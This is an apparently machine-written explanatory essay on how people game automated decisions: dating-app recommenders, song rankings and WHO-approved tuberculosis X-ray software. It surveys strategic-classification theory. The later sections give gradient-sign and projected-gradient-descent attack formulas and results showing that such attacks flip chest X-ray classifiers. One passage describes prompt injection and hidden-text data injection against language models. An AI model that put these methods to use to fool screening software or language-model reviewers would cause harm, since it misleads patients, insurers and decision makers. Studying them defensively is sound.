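# Gaming automated decisions: how people cheat the systems that rank dating profiles, recommend content and screen chest X-rays

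## What it means to game an automated decision

Gaming an automated decision means changing the information a computer system receives in order to change its decision, without changing the facts it is supposed to judge. Many of these systems now use deep learning, a technique in which a program learns from many examples which patterns go with which answer. Dating apps use it to choose which profiles to show, music and social media platforms use it to rank songs and posts, and tuberculosis programmes use it to sort chest X-rays into clear and suspicious. People stand to gain from each of these decisions, and some of them would get nothing if the system had accurate information.

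*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with the example of books in a family's home. The number of books correlates with a child's success at school, so an admissions office might use that number in its software. Parents who learn of this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. This raises the number without making the child any better prepared, and the number soon becomes useless to the office. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

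### Scores, thresholds and qualification

An *instance* is the single item that the system decides on, such as a profile, a post, an X-ray or a job application. Software gives the instance a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. The *favourable outcome* is the decision that the manipulator wants. An instance is *qualified* if a system deciding on the true facts about it would grant that outcome, and *unqualified* otherwise.

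In tuberculosis screening, the operator sets the threshold, and every X-ray on the same side of it gets the same answer. In a ranking, the threshold depends on the scores of the items being ranked. If the screen has room for ten songs, the threshold is the tenth song's score, so someone who pushes an unqualified song into third place also pushes another song off the screen.

The truth about an instance is also more definite in some settings than in others. A laboratory can test a patient for tuberculosis bacteria. A dating profile's claims about age, work and appearance are true or false, though intentions are harder to establish. For a song, the nearest thing to a truth is what listeners would have done without interference, which no one can observe directly.

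### Gaming, improvement and honest self-presentation

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) uses cause and effect to distinguish gaming a decision rule from improving in response to it. A person games the rule if their response changes the prediction but not the underlying truth, and improves if it changes the truth for the better. In the paper's example, a software company's hiring filter counts contributions to open-source projects, which volunteers write in public, and applicants respond by contributing more. If writing such code makes people better engineers, the applicants have improved. If good engineers simply tend to write such code, the extra contributions only raise the applicants' scores. Applicants do the same thing in both cases, so the company cannot tell from its records of contributions whether they are improving or gaming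 the filter. Intuition is also a poor guide. The paper cites empirical evidence suggesting that rewarding employees for punctuality does not raise productivity, although it sounds as if it would.

If gaming means changing a prediction without changing the quality being predicted, it includes honest self-presentation. A competent engineer who clearly rewrites a badly written résumé changes the prediction without changing her skill. She differs from a cheat because she moves the decision towards the one a fully informed system would make, rather than away from it. Platforms also help users present themselves well. Global Dating Insights' *Tinder reveals how its AI photo ranking system functions* describes a model that the dating app Tinder uses to order a user's own photographs. It ranked pairs of photographs correctly about 76% of the time in offline tests, against 68% for its predecessor,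 and likes, matches and conversations rose in live trials without any user having to lie. A ten-year-old photograph of the user is a harder case because it is genuine but misleading.

Hardt and colleagues reserve the word "gaming" for methods that break no rule. The wider sense also covers fraud, such as submitting another man's X-ray. Like owning unread books, which is legal, this changes the system's input but not the facts it is meant to assess. The word also carries a judgement, which Miller and colleagues point out usually reflects the interests of whoever runs the system. They cite Burrell and colleagues, who argue that people can have a legitimate claim to some control over how a rule treats them, whether or not their conduct counts as gaming.

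### How a profile, a song and an X-ray get their decisions

A fraudster might assemble a dating profile from a false age, an invented job and a handsome stranger's photographs. Tinder says it starts matching people by location, distance, age and gender preference, then adds interests, lifestyle descriptions and cues it groups under "similar photos". According to Hinge's *How We Connect Daters*, the company introduced a deep-learning recommender in 2025 that uses stated preferences and activity on the app to predict both whom a user might like and who is likely to like the user back.

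Dating apps differ from most other recommendation systems because they also predict whether the person recommended would like the user back. *Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (Palomares, Porcel and colleagues, 2020), a survey of software that matches people with people, describes the usual design. The system computes one score for how much person *x* would like person *y* and another for how much *y* would like *x*, then combines them, often with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18. Under this design, a fraudster gains little by liking everyone. His photographs and text have to raise the score for how much other people would like him. Once both scores are high enough for a given user, his profile appears on her screen, without the scores.

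Song recommendation is a one-sided version of the same process. Palomares and colleagues distinguish content-based recommendation, which offers people things similar to what they liked before, from collaborative filtering, which offers them what similar people liked. Suppose a listener has forty favourite songs in common with three strangers, and all three also play a song she has never heard. Collaborative filtering raises her predicted liking for that song. The system predicts her liking for every candidate song, sorts the results and shows her the top of the list. It need not analyse how the songs sound. A song's rank depends on records of what other accounts have played, and on most platforms anyone can open an account. Social networks rank posts in much the same way, using likes and shares instead of plays.

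For chest X-rays, developers train a neural network, a program made of many layers of adjustable numbers, on films that already carry a diagnosis. Siddiqi and Javaid (2024) explain in *Deep Learning for Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-ray Images* that the network derives its own features from the images as training adjusts those numbers until its answers fit the diagnoses. Nobody describes pneumonia or tuberculosis to it. The trained network maps the pixels of a film to a score.

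The tuberculosis products that the World Health Organization (WHO) has assessed give each chest X-ray an abnormality score, and the user sets the threshold above which a person goes on to further tests, according to WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*. A lower threshold catches more cases but also flags more healthy people. For WHO's assessment, the evaluators set each product to catch 90% of laboratory-confirmed cases. At that setting, a programme that screens 1,000 people, 40 of whom have tuberculosis, will on average miss four of the 40 cases without anyone cheating. If someone doctored an X-ray to hide a fifth case, it would look like another ordinary miss.

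### Where software may read the film alone

In most hospitals a person still reads chest X-rays. The clearest official permission for software to replace that person is for tuberculosis. For people aged 15 and over in populations that need screening, WHO recommends that software "may be used in place of human readers", both for screening and for sorting patients who arrive at a clinic with symptoms. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rates the certainty of the evidence as low.

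WHO permitted the software because many countries have too few trained readers and because readers disagree with one another. Its expert group looked at three products in three independent evaluations and found that the accuracy of software and of people overlapped so much that neither was clearly better. The permission covers only frontal digital films and tuberculosis of the lungs, and WHO lists the software's inability to detect other lung diseases as a drawback. WHO (2025) kept the recommendation in a later guideline. WHO's *Screening and Triage of TB using Computer Aided Detection Software*, a technical specification for manufacturers, describes products that "can replace an interpreting radiologist".

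WHO had approved six products by June 2025, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a reprint of WHO's notice. In it, WHO also reminds programmes that people who screen positive need a confirmatory test before treatment. A manipulator can exploit the fact that a laboratory checks the software's positive results but not its negative ones. People who screen negative go home or, in a clinic, go on to tests for other illnesses.

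Europe has a second kind of autonomous reading, but the evidence for it comes from the companies that sell it. Oxipit, a Lithuanian developer, states that its product ChestLink holds a European Class IIb certificate to report on chest X-rays without abnormalities, with no radiologist involved. According to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, the software reports and signs off the films it finds normal, and the rest go to a radiologist. Sectra, which sells imaging systems to hospitals, has a stake in the claim because it agreed to buy Oxipit. The companies expected the deal to close in March 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra to acquire AI radiology developer Oxipit*.

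ChestLink passes only a small share of chest X-rays as normal. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* describes a Danish test on X-rays from hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Radiologists judged 429 of the X-rays normal, and the software classified 120 of those as normal with enough confidence to pass them. That is 28% of the normal X-rays and 7.8% of all the examinations. To get a diseased X-ray passed, someone would have to make it look more clearly normal than most healthy ones do.

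Britain does not allow software to report X-rays autonomously. The Royal College of Radiologists' *IR(ME)R* (2026), guidance on medical X-ray law, quotes the health department's position that such software "cannot be used autonomously". For England, the NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* adds that only trained human operators can be responsible for evaluating X-rays. Even Oxipit's *UKIO 2025 reflections* (2025) accepts that autonomous reporting is ruled out there unless conditions are met, such as a radiologist signing the report.

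Hall (2026) describes First Read, a product that drafts chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to approve. The US regulator has not yet cleared even this, according to Imaging Technology News (2026). Yet there is pressure to automate further. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that the head of New York's public hospital system told a conference that it could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if the rules permitted.

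### Both errors have a buyer

The decision a manipulator wants is obvious for a dating profile or a song, but for an X-ray it depends on the person. The Royal College of Radiologists lists health assessments for employment, immigration and insurance among the non-medical reasons for taking an X-ray. An applicant with tuberculosis who needs a visa, a job or insurance cover wants a diseased film to pass as clear. A healthy worker claiming compensation for damaged lungs, or a healthy policyholder claiming a payment for serious illness, wants a clear film to pass as diseased.

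Someone hiding a disease and someone faking one need scores on opposite sides of the same threshold, so no setting defends against both. Lowering the threshold makes a disease harder to hide but easier to fake. A confirmatory test would expose the faked disease if whoever pays the claim asks for the test.

### Four routes to a wrong decision

Manipulators can alter a genuine input, such as a patient's own X-ray or a photograph of the real person. They may retouch it visibly or, more subtly, turn it into an *adversarial example*, an input with changes that people often cannot see but that cause a model to misjudge it. This works because the score depends on every pixel, and a digital X-ray has millions. A faint change to one pixel barely moves the score, but many faint changes that push it in the same direction add up. Finding the right changes is easiest in a *white-box attack*, where the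 attacker knows the model's internal parameters. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker doesn't know them and has to learn from the outside, for instance from the model's outputs. Keeping a decision rule secret offers limited protection. Hardt and colleagues warn that its details may leak and that outsiders can often infer them from its decisions.

People can cheat a system by fabricating or swapping its input, even if the model has no weakness. If an applicant with tuberculosis sends a healthy cousin to the X-ray appointment, the software reads the film correctly and the decision about the applicant is still wrong. Preventing this takes an identity check rather than a more accurate classifier, and the Royal College of Radiologists cautions that confirming identity may be more complex in immigration cases. The X-ray could also be computer-generated. Researchers wanted synthetic chest X-rays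 as extra training material, and Siddiqi and Javaid report that well-trained image generators produce ones indistinguishable from real X-rays. On dating apps, the equivalents are stolen photographs and generated faces.

When a decision depends on other people's behaviour, a manipulator can fake that behaviour by inventing people. This is *fake-profile injection*, the addition of false users or false ratings to the data from which a recommender learns. To promote a song, for example, a manipulator leaves the song unchanged and creates fake listeners who play it alongside well-known songs, so that they resemble real listeners. Collaborative filtering then works as designed and predicts that people with similar tastes will enjoy the song. Fake profiles cannot change an X-ray classifier's score for a film, because that score depends on the film alone, though someone could tamper with the classifier's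 training images.

The fourth route is text that a language model will read. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, take in their operator's instructions and the document they are assessing as one stream of words, with no firm barrier between the two. In *prompt injection*, an author exploits this by placing words in the document that the model treats as instructions, so that it departs from its task. *Data injection* adds content hidden from human readers, such as skills that an applicant lacks, which raises the score without giving the model any instructions.

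The same routes turn up well beyond dating, media and medicine:

- In lending, a borrower can dress up the account history that a credit model examines.
- In hiring, an applicant can hide invented qualifications in a résumé that software reads first.
- In identity checks, an impostor can show a face-matching system somebody else's face or a synthetic one.
- In peer review, an author can address hidden text to the language model that a tired reviewer may consult.

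### Who is harmed

Four groups can lose by a gamed decision, and court files and victims' complaints document some of the losses.

- The decision maker acts on a false answer. An insurer pays for a disease that the claimant does not have, or a platform recommends songs that its listeners skip. Hardt and colleagues add that a classifier's accuracy may deteriorate sharply under gaming.
- A qualified person loses the place that the manipulator took. This happens wherever places are limited, as in a shortlist or a feed. It does not happen directly in tuberculosis screening, where one all-clear takes nothing from the next person in the queue.
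- A third party meets the wrongly accepted instance: the woman who trusts the fraudster's profile, or the colleagues who share an office with someone whose infectious tuberculosis the software passed as clear.
- Honest people face the stricter checks that follow. They send more documents, wait longer, or sit for a second X-ray and a second dose of radiation. Theorists call the cost that qualified people must pay to get through a hardened rule its *social burden*.

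## What theory predicts when people know the rule

*Strategic classification* is the study of decision rules when the people being judged know the rule and change their features to suit it. Features are the facts the software takes in, such as a test score or a number of followers. Theorists have worked out what happens to a rule under these conditions, and who is harmed when the decision maker responds by making it stricter.

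### The game between the rule and the people it judges

Hardt and colleagues model the decision as a game with two moves. The decision maker goes first and publishes a rule *f*, which accepts some features and rejects others. Each person sees the rule and may then change their features from *x* to *x′*, at a cost *c*(*x*, *x′*). They choose the *x′* that gives the largest value of

*f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*),

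where *f*(*x′*) is what the resulting decision is worth to them. A person whom the rule would reject therefore games it if the cheapest way to get accepted costs less than acceptance is worth, and otherwise does nothing. The decision maker anticipates all this and looks for the rule that will be most accurate after everyone has moved. Accuracy here means agreement with what people deserved on their original features.

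The main result is that a decision maker can find a nearly optimal rule quickly, from a manageable number of labelled examples, if the costs are *separable*. A separable cost is a number that depends only on where the person ends up minus a number that depends only on where they started, or zero if that difference is negative. For example, going from 50 books in the home to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and getting rid of books is free.

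With separable costs, every rule is equivalent to a cut-off on a single scale of expense, so a complicated rule has no advantage over a simple one. For example, a school that accepted only households with 80 to 90 books would admit the same families as one that accepted 80 or more, because families with more than 90 could give some away. The algorithm tries the possible cut-offs on the labelled examples, allows for how far people will move, and keeps the one with the fewest errors.

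The guarantee is that this rule will probably perform nearly as well as any rule could under gaming, but even the best rule may perform poorly. If unread books were free, the best rule would do no better than one that ignored books.

Some costs are not separable. If the cost of a change is the distance between two points, for example, moving in any direction costs something. Hardt and colleagues prove that for distances in general, no efficient algorithm can always get very close to the best rule unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even if the decision maker already knows what every person deserves.

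They also tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half labelled as spam. They guessed how reluctant a spammer would be to make each change. Adding words is easy, but removing a web link often defeats the purpose of the message. They then calculated how spammers whose reluctance differed from the guess would respond. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when the guess was well off and the spammers changed their reviews only a little. The responses came from the model's formula rather than from real spammers, so the test is evidence that the method tolerates wrong guesses, but not that spammers behave this way.

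### A threshold worked through

Suppose a college admits applicants on a score from 0 to 100, and those with a true score of 60 or more are qualified. Applicants will raise their scores by up to 10 points to get in, but beyond that the effort outweighs the benefit of admission. If the college sets its threshold at 60, everyone with a true score of 50 or more gets in, including unqualified people between 50 and 60. If it raises the threshold to 70, only people with true scores of 60 or more get in, so every decision is correct.

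This accuracy burdens qualified people between 60 and 70. An applicant at 65 has to spend 0.5 on five points that don't make her a better student, or the college will reject her. If nobody gamed the score, she would have got in without spending anything.

A second group of applicants might pay 0.2 a point, perhaps because they have to borrow money for coaching. They can afford only 5 points, so they need a true score of 65 to reach the threshold of 70. The college therefore rejects qualified members of this group with true scores between 60 and 65, while admitting people with the same true scores from the first group.

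*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measures this harm as *social burden*, the least a qualified person would have to spend to get accepted, averaged over all qualified people. The measure counts this amount even if the person would not spend it. A qualified applicant at 62 who needs 8 more points at 0.2 each counts as 1.6, although she would never spend that on acceptance worth 1. Milli and colleagues prefer this measure because it does not assume that people respond rationally, an assumption they doubt.

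The table gives the results for three thresholds if qualified people in both groups are spread evenly between 60 and 100.

| Threshold | Lowest true score admitted at 0.1 a point | Social burden at 0.1 a point | Lowest true score admitted at 0.2 a point | Social burden at 0.2 a point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 50 | 0 | 55 | 0 |
| 65 | 55 | 0.031 | 60 | 0.063 |
| 70 | 60 | 0.125 | 65 | 0.250 |

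Milli and colleagues prove that the trade-off is general. They assume that looking less qualified costs nothing and that looking more qualified costs more the further a person goes. Then any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the ordinary rule also imposes a higher social burden. For the group whose cost is 0.1 a point, raising the threshold from 60 to 70 steadily increases both accuracy and the burden. Above 70, accuracy falls and the burden keeps rising, because the college starts to reject qualified people who can't afford to raise their scores enough.

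Earlier work had mostly studied the two ends of this range, where the decision maker either ignores gaming or maximises accuracy. Milli and colleagues argue that many decision makers should choose a point between them. One example is an aid organisation that uses software to decide where to send help after a disaster. A strict rule would be cruel to people in need, who may find it very hard to change how they look to the software, but a lax rule would give scarce supplies to people who gamed it.

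A lower threshold can also be stable. If the threshold is 65 and the first group's true scores are spread evenly along the scale, applicants with true scores between 55 and 65 all end up at 65, and half of them are qualified. A college looking at these gamed scores would have no reason to change its rule. Milli and colleagues show that stable thresholds form a range, here from 65 to 70, with the most accurate at the top, and that the lower ones impose less burden.

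### Unequal effects on groups

No single threshold is right for both groups of applicants. At 65, the college judges the second group perfectly but admits unqualified people from the first. At 68, the first group gets in from 58 and the second from 63, so the college still admits some unqualified people from the first group and now rejects some qualified people from the second. According to Milli and colleagues, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan found the same pattern in a separate model. Hu and colleagues also found that subsidising the disadvantaged group's costs could leave everyone worse off.

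A rule can burden groups unequally even if raising a score is equally hard for everyone. Milli and colleagues give the example of software that marks down job applications for grammatical errors. Careless applicants make such errors, but so do careful applicants writing in a second language. Qualified second-language writers therefore tend to start with lower scores, and when the threshold rises, more of them have to raise their scores further to pass.

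Milli and colleagues found this kind of difference in 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. The researchers then assumed a fixed cost for each point of change and calculated the burden at different lending thresholds. The gap between the two groups widened as the threshold rose, and widened faster if black borrowers were assumed to face a higher cost per point. These costs are assumptions, and the calculation does not establish how much either group actually games its scores.

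Braverman and Garg (2020) point out in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* that a group less able to game is at a disadvantage because it shares a rule with another group. If the college could set a separate threshold for each group, it would choose 70 for the first and 65 for the second, whose members are less able to game. The second group would then have about half the burden of the first, 0.063 against 0.125, because the college has less gaming to guard against. In practice the decision maker may not know who belongs to which group, or may not be allowed to treat the groups differently.

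### Why improvement requires causal knowledge

The college example assumes that the extra points make nobody a better student. In real cases, whether that is true is often the hardest thing to know, as it was for the company whose hiring filter counted open-source contributions.

Miller and colleagues prove that a decision maker who wants people to improve can't avoid working out what causes what. They imagine a perfect method for designing incentives. It takes in data and how hard each feature is to change, and it either produces a rule that makes people improve or reports that no such rule exists. Suppose someone gives it data on skill and open-source contributions, with skill as the target, and specifies that people can change only their contributions. The method will find a rule if contributing builds skill, and will report that none exists if skill merely leads people to contribute.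 Its output therefore shows which of the two causes the other.

Repeating this for every linked pair of features would reveal the whole causal structure. Observational data alone generally can't reveal that structure, so finding it usually takes an experiment. A company therefore can't generally work out how to reward improvement from its records of past applicants, however many it has. The proof assumes that people can always improve an outcome by changing one of its causes, which Miller and colleagues show is true in a broad class of cases but not in all.

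A decision maker can't solve the problem just by removing every feature that is not a cause of quality. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which the rule uses only a symptom of quality and people still improve, because the easiest way to change the symptom also changes the cause of quality. An exam mark, for example, is only a symptom of knowledge, but if invigilators make copying difficult, studying becomes the easiest way to raise it.

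The causal question is easy to answer for much deliberate fraud, because editing an X-ray does not change the patient's lungs and inventing listeners does not make a song better. It is harder to answer in lending, hiring and education.

### Whether secrecy helps

Hiding a rule may not stop people from gaming it, because, as Hardt and colleagues warn, rules leak. Secrecy can also make decisions less accurate, even while it lasts. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) describes a study by Ghalme and colleagues of people who have to infer a hidden rule from its past decisions. Ghalme and colleagues use the term "price of opacity" for the accuracy that the decision maker loses by hiding the rule, and they show that this loss can be considerable under certain assumptions.

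The college example suggests how this could happen. A threshold of 70 is accurate only if a qualified applicant at 62 knows that she has to reach 70. If she infers from her friends' results that 66 is enough, she spends 0.4 to get there and the college still rejects her. With a threshold of 60, all qualified applicants get in without changing their scores, so only unqualified applicants can guess wrong. Secrecy therefore helps a college that has kept its ordinary threshold, but it can hurt one that has raised its threshold and relies on qualified applicants to game it.

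A decision maker can also reveal part of the rule. Geary and Gouk report that Cohen and colleagues studied how a decision maker chooses what to disclose to keep its decisions as accurate as possible.

People may also learn a secret rule gradually. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Because knowledge spreads this way, the researchers suggest that a decision maker could start with the ordinary threshold and raise it gradually.

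### Whether randomised rules help

A decision maker can also publish a rule that includes a lottery. Suppose the college rejects everyone below 55 and accepts everyone above 65. Between those scores, the chance of acceptance rises by just under 10 percentage points for each extra point. Each extra point costs an applicant 0.1 but raises their expected gain by slightly less than that, so nobody has a reason to game the score.

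If 100 applicants are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the lottery gives about 2.5 of them the wrong decision on average. A threshold of 70 gets every decision right, but the ten applicants between 60 and 70 spend an average of 0.5 each on gaming, or 5 in total. Braverman and Garg define a rule's *efficiency* as its accuracy minus what qualified people spend on gaming. On this measure, the lottery loses about 2.5 and the threshold loses 5. They prove that for a broad class of cost functions on a single feature, at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to game.

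Lotteries can also be more accurate than any fixed rule, particularly when scores have a maximum. In one of Braverman and Garg's examples, half the population starts at a score of 1 and half at 2, only those who start at 2 are qualified, and moving up takes effort worth half as much as being accepted. Every fixed rule gets half the decisions wrong, because people at 1 can move to 2 and the decision maker can't require a higher score. If the decision maker instead accepts everyone at 2 and a random half of those at 1, people at 1 gain nothing by moving and 75% of decisions are right.

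Geary and Gouk extend the result to rules that use any number of features. The best randomised rule is never worse than the best fixed one, because a randomised rule can put all its probability on a single fixed rule. They prove that it is strictly better if the best fixed rule still makes some mistakes and there are at least two equally good fixed rules that people cannot game with the same response. For example, an employer with two equally informative tests could ask applicants to sit both and then mark one at random. An applicant who wants to cheat then has to cheat on both tests or risk cheating on the wrong one.

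A serious weakness of lotteries is that the decision maker is tempted to abandon them. Once everyone submits honest scores because of the lottery, the college could make perfect decisions by accepting everyone at 60 or above. If applicants expect that, they will game the scores again. Braverman and Garg prove that, for the costs they study, the decision maker faces this temptation whenever a randomised rule is more accurate than the best fixed one. The lottery therefore works only if the decision maker is bound to keep it. The law may also require the same outcome for applicants with the same features, and Geary and Gouk accept that regulation may limit the use of randomised rules.

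Braverman and Garg propose making the features less precise, for instance by limiting what the decision maker can see. In some of their constructed examples, this made decisions more accurate and more equal between groups. This approach is easier to enforce than a lottery because a decision maker can't use information it never received.

### Rules that lead people to improve

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can manipulate their score, improve or do nothing. Improvement takes more effort than manipulation but usually raises the score further, and it also makes the person qualified. The effect of either action depends partly on chance.

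A simplified version shows why a higher threshold can encourage people to improve. Suppose cheating on a test takes 0.3 units of effort and adds 10 points, while studying takes 0.6 and adds 20. With the threshold at 60, an unqualified student at 52 cheats because it is the easier way to get in. With the threshold at 70, cheating would take her only to 62, so she studies and reaches 72. But a qualified student at 65, who had no reason to do anything when the threshold was 60, now cheats because 10 points are enough for her to get in.

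In their full model, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh also find that a firm sets a higher threshold when it anticipates gaming. Fewer unqualified people then get in by manipulation, but the number of qualified people who do so rises. If improving is easy enough, more people of both kinds improve. If it is too hard, nobody does, and the higher threshold changes only who manipulates. The proof assumes, among other restrictive conditions, that score distributions are symmetrical and that manipulation works equally well for qualified and unqualified people.

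Fairness requirements can reduce the incentive to improve. If a firm that ignores gaming lowers the threshold for a disadvantaged group to equalise acceptance rates, unqualified members of that group have more reason to manipulate and less reason to improve. In simulations based on credit-score statistics, a firm that anticipated gaming could meet the same fairness requirement without reducing the incentive to improve.

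These results assume the firm already knows that studying improves people and cheating does not. Miller and colleagues show that the firm needs this causal knowledge. The results also apply only to people who can improve. An applicant with tuberculosis can get treatment before his visa X-ray, and a musician can write a better song, but a romance fraudster can't become the man in his stolen photographs.

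### How well the assumptions fit malicious actors

Most of this theory describes students, borrowers and job applicants who present themselves a little too well. Its assumptions fit determined cheats less well.

The decision maker has to know roughly what gaming costs, and the basic models assume that everyone faces the same costs and the same reward. But a fraud ring can spread the expense of its tools over thousands of attempts. If its cost is 0.02 a point and an honest applicant's is 0.1, the ring can profitably add up to 50 points to its score, and keeping it out would take a threshold of 110 on a scale that ends at 100. A fraudster who faces the ordinary cost but stands to gain five times as much can add just as many points. Every rise in the threshold adds to the burden on honest people, even if it does nothing to stop the ring. Hardt and colleagues' spam test does not address this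 problem, because its errors in cost applied to all spammers alike.

That test does, however, point to a kind of loss that professionals can't avoid. A spammer who removes the link to get past a filter loses the benefit of the message, and a romance fraudster who never asks for money is hard to detect but earns nothing.

People also have to respond rationally, and cheats are probably more likely to do so than honest people. A professional cheat studies the rule, while an honest applicant may not know that others are gaming it or may think it wrong to join them. With a threshold of 70, qualified people with true scores between 60 and 70 have to game their scores to get in. If half of them don't, the college rejects five qualified people out of every 100 applicants in the evenly spread population. It still admits everyone from the fraud ring with a true score of 20 or more.

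The models let each person respond once, but a manipulator with many accounts can keep trying and learn about the rule from each rejection. Repeated attempts are especially damaging to lotteries. In the college's lottery, an unqualified applicant at 58 has about a 30% chance of acceptance. If that applicant could enter ten times under different names, with an independent draw each time, the chance of getting in at least once would be about 97%.

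The models also assume that people act separately, so one person's features do not depend on what others do. Fake-profile injection breaks this assumption, because fake listeners change a song's rank. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh mention Uber drivers who coordinate to trigger higher fares, but they leave coordination out of their model.

Nearly all the worked results concern a single score or a few numbers. Hardt and colleagues' theorem applies to images only if the cost of turning any image into any other is separable. The natural cost is how different the altered image looks, which is a kind of distance, and distances are generally not separable. Without a separable cost, their efficient algorithm loses its guarantee, although their hardness result does not prove that any particular image problem is unsolvable.

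Raising the threshold is also less effective for images. It works in the college example because a large change in score is much harder to achieve than a small one. Laboratory attacks on chest X-ray classifiers show that this isn't true of adversarial examples. If it is easy to move a film's score from one end of the scale to the other, a programme can't keep manipulated films out by moving the threshold, and has to make films harder to alter or replace.

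## Laboratory attacks on chest X-ray classifiers

Faint changes to an X-ray can together reverse a classifier's decision. A classifier much simpler than a neural network is enough to show how the changes add up.

### Why a faint change can flip a decision

Suppose a classifier works on images of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get a score. It reports disease if the score is above zero. One patient's film scores 0.5.

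Someone who knows the weights can darken every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01, which is 1% of the range from black to white, and brighten every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, but the 10,000 changes together lower it by 1, to −0.5, so the film passes as clear.

Random noise of the same strength typically moves the score by only about 0.01, because about half of its changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. A classifier can therefore cope well with grainy films and still fail on one that somebody has altered on purpose. Concentrating the change in one place doesn't work either, because turning a single pixel from white to black moves the score by 0.01 at most.

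A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. But Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that researchers generally attribute adversarial examples to the parts of a network that behave linearly over short distances. Close to any one image, the network acts much like the simple classifier, with weights that apply only near that image.

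### The gradient-sign formula

Those local weights are called the *gradient*. It has one number per pixel, which is how fast an output rises as that pixel gets brighter. Attackers usually take the gradient of the *loss*, *L*, which measures how badly the network's answer fits a given label. Developers train a network by adjusting its internal numbers to make the loss small, while an attacker changes only the image.

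Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020), in *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, give the formula in two versions. To cause any error at all, the attacker adds to the image *x* the change

ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *C*(*x*))).

Here *C*(*x*) is the network's label for the unaltered image, ∇ₓ*L* is the gradient of the loss, "sign" turns each number in the gradient into +1 or −1, and ε is the amount by which each pixel may change. In words, the attacker works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the present answer fit worse, and moves the pixel that way by ε. To get a chosen label *y*, the attacker adds

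−ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*)),

which moves every pixel in the direction that makes *y* fit better. For the simple classifier this gives the change described above, and no other change of at most 0.01 per pixel would lower the score further.

An attack is useful for gaming only if it produces the label the attacker wants. A visa applicant hiding tuberculosis gains little if the software reports pneumonia instead. If the only labels are "healthy" and "diseased", an attack that causes any error on a diseased patient's X-ray is just as useful, because the wrong label is always "healthy".

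A single step often falls short, since the gradient changes as the image changes. The iterated version, called projected gradient descent, takes small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*))),

where *x*ₜ is the image after *t* steps, *y* is now the correct label and α is the size of a step. The symbol Π stands for a correction: if a pixel has drifted more than ε from its original brightness, the attacker moves it back to that limit. The finished image is as close to the original as before, but it has usually moved the network's output much further.

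### The study behind the medical fraud argument

Finlayson and colleagues first circulated their paper in 2018, and later researchers have repeatedly cited its argument that medical software is an attractive target for fraud. They used public images to build one classifier for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, one for melanoma in skin photographs, and one for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. All three started from ResNet-50, a standard network already trained on everyday photographs.

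The researchers used two kinds of attack. Projected gradient descent altered the picture in ways that they judged invisible to people. The adversarial patch covered part of the picture with a conspicuous image. They optimised each patch over the whole training set, in many positions and at many angles, so that it would work on any picture. In the white-box tests, they calculated the attack using the target network itself. In the black-box tests, they calculated it using a separately trained network of the same design, then tried it on the target. As a control, they pasted in patches from ordinary medical images that the classifier had most confidently given the label the attack was meant to produce.

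The table gives the accuracy of each classifier.

| Attack | Retina photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible changes, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible changes, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

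Finlayson and colleagues pushed every image towards its wrong label, so these figures count errors in both directions. At zero accuracy, every X-ray of a collapsed lung was classified as healthy and every healthy one as a collapsed lung, so a person hiding the condition and a person faking it would both have succeeded. The black-box accuracy of 15.1% is less informative because it doesn't show how many errors were of each kind.

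Changing the decision threshold would not have made the X-ray classifier useful again after the attacks. A common measure, AUROC, gives the chance that a classifier scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing. The white-box attack cut it from 0.937 to 0.000, and the black-box attack cut it to 0.014. At an AUROC of 0, any threshold low enough to catch one diseased image also flags every healthy one. The classifier's average confidence was 96.1% on the original images and 100% on the white-box ones, so sending low-confidence cases to a human reader would not have caught the errors either.

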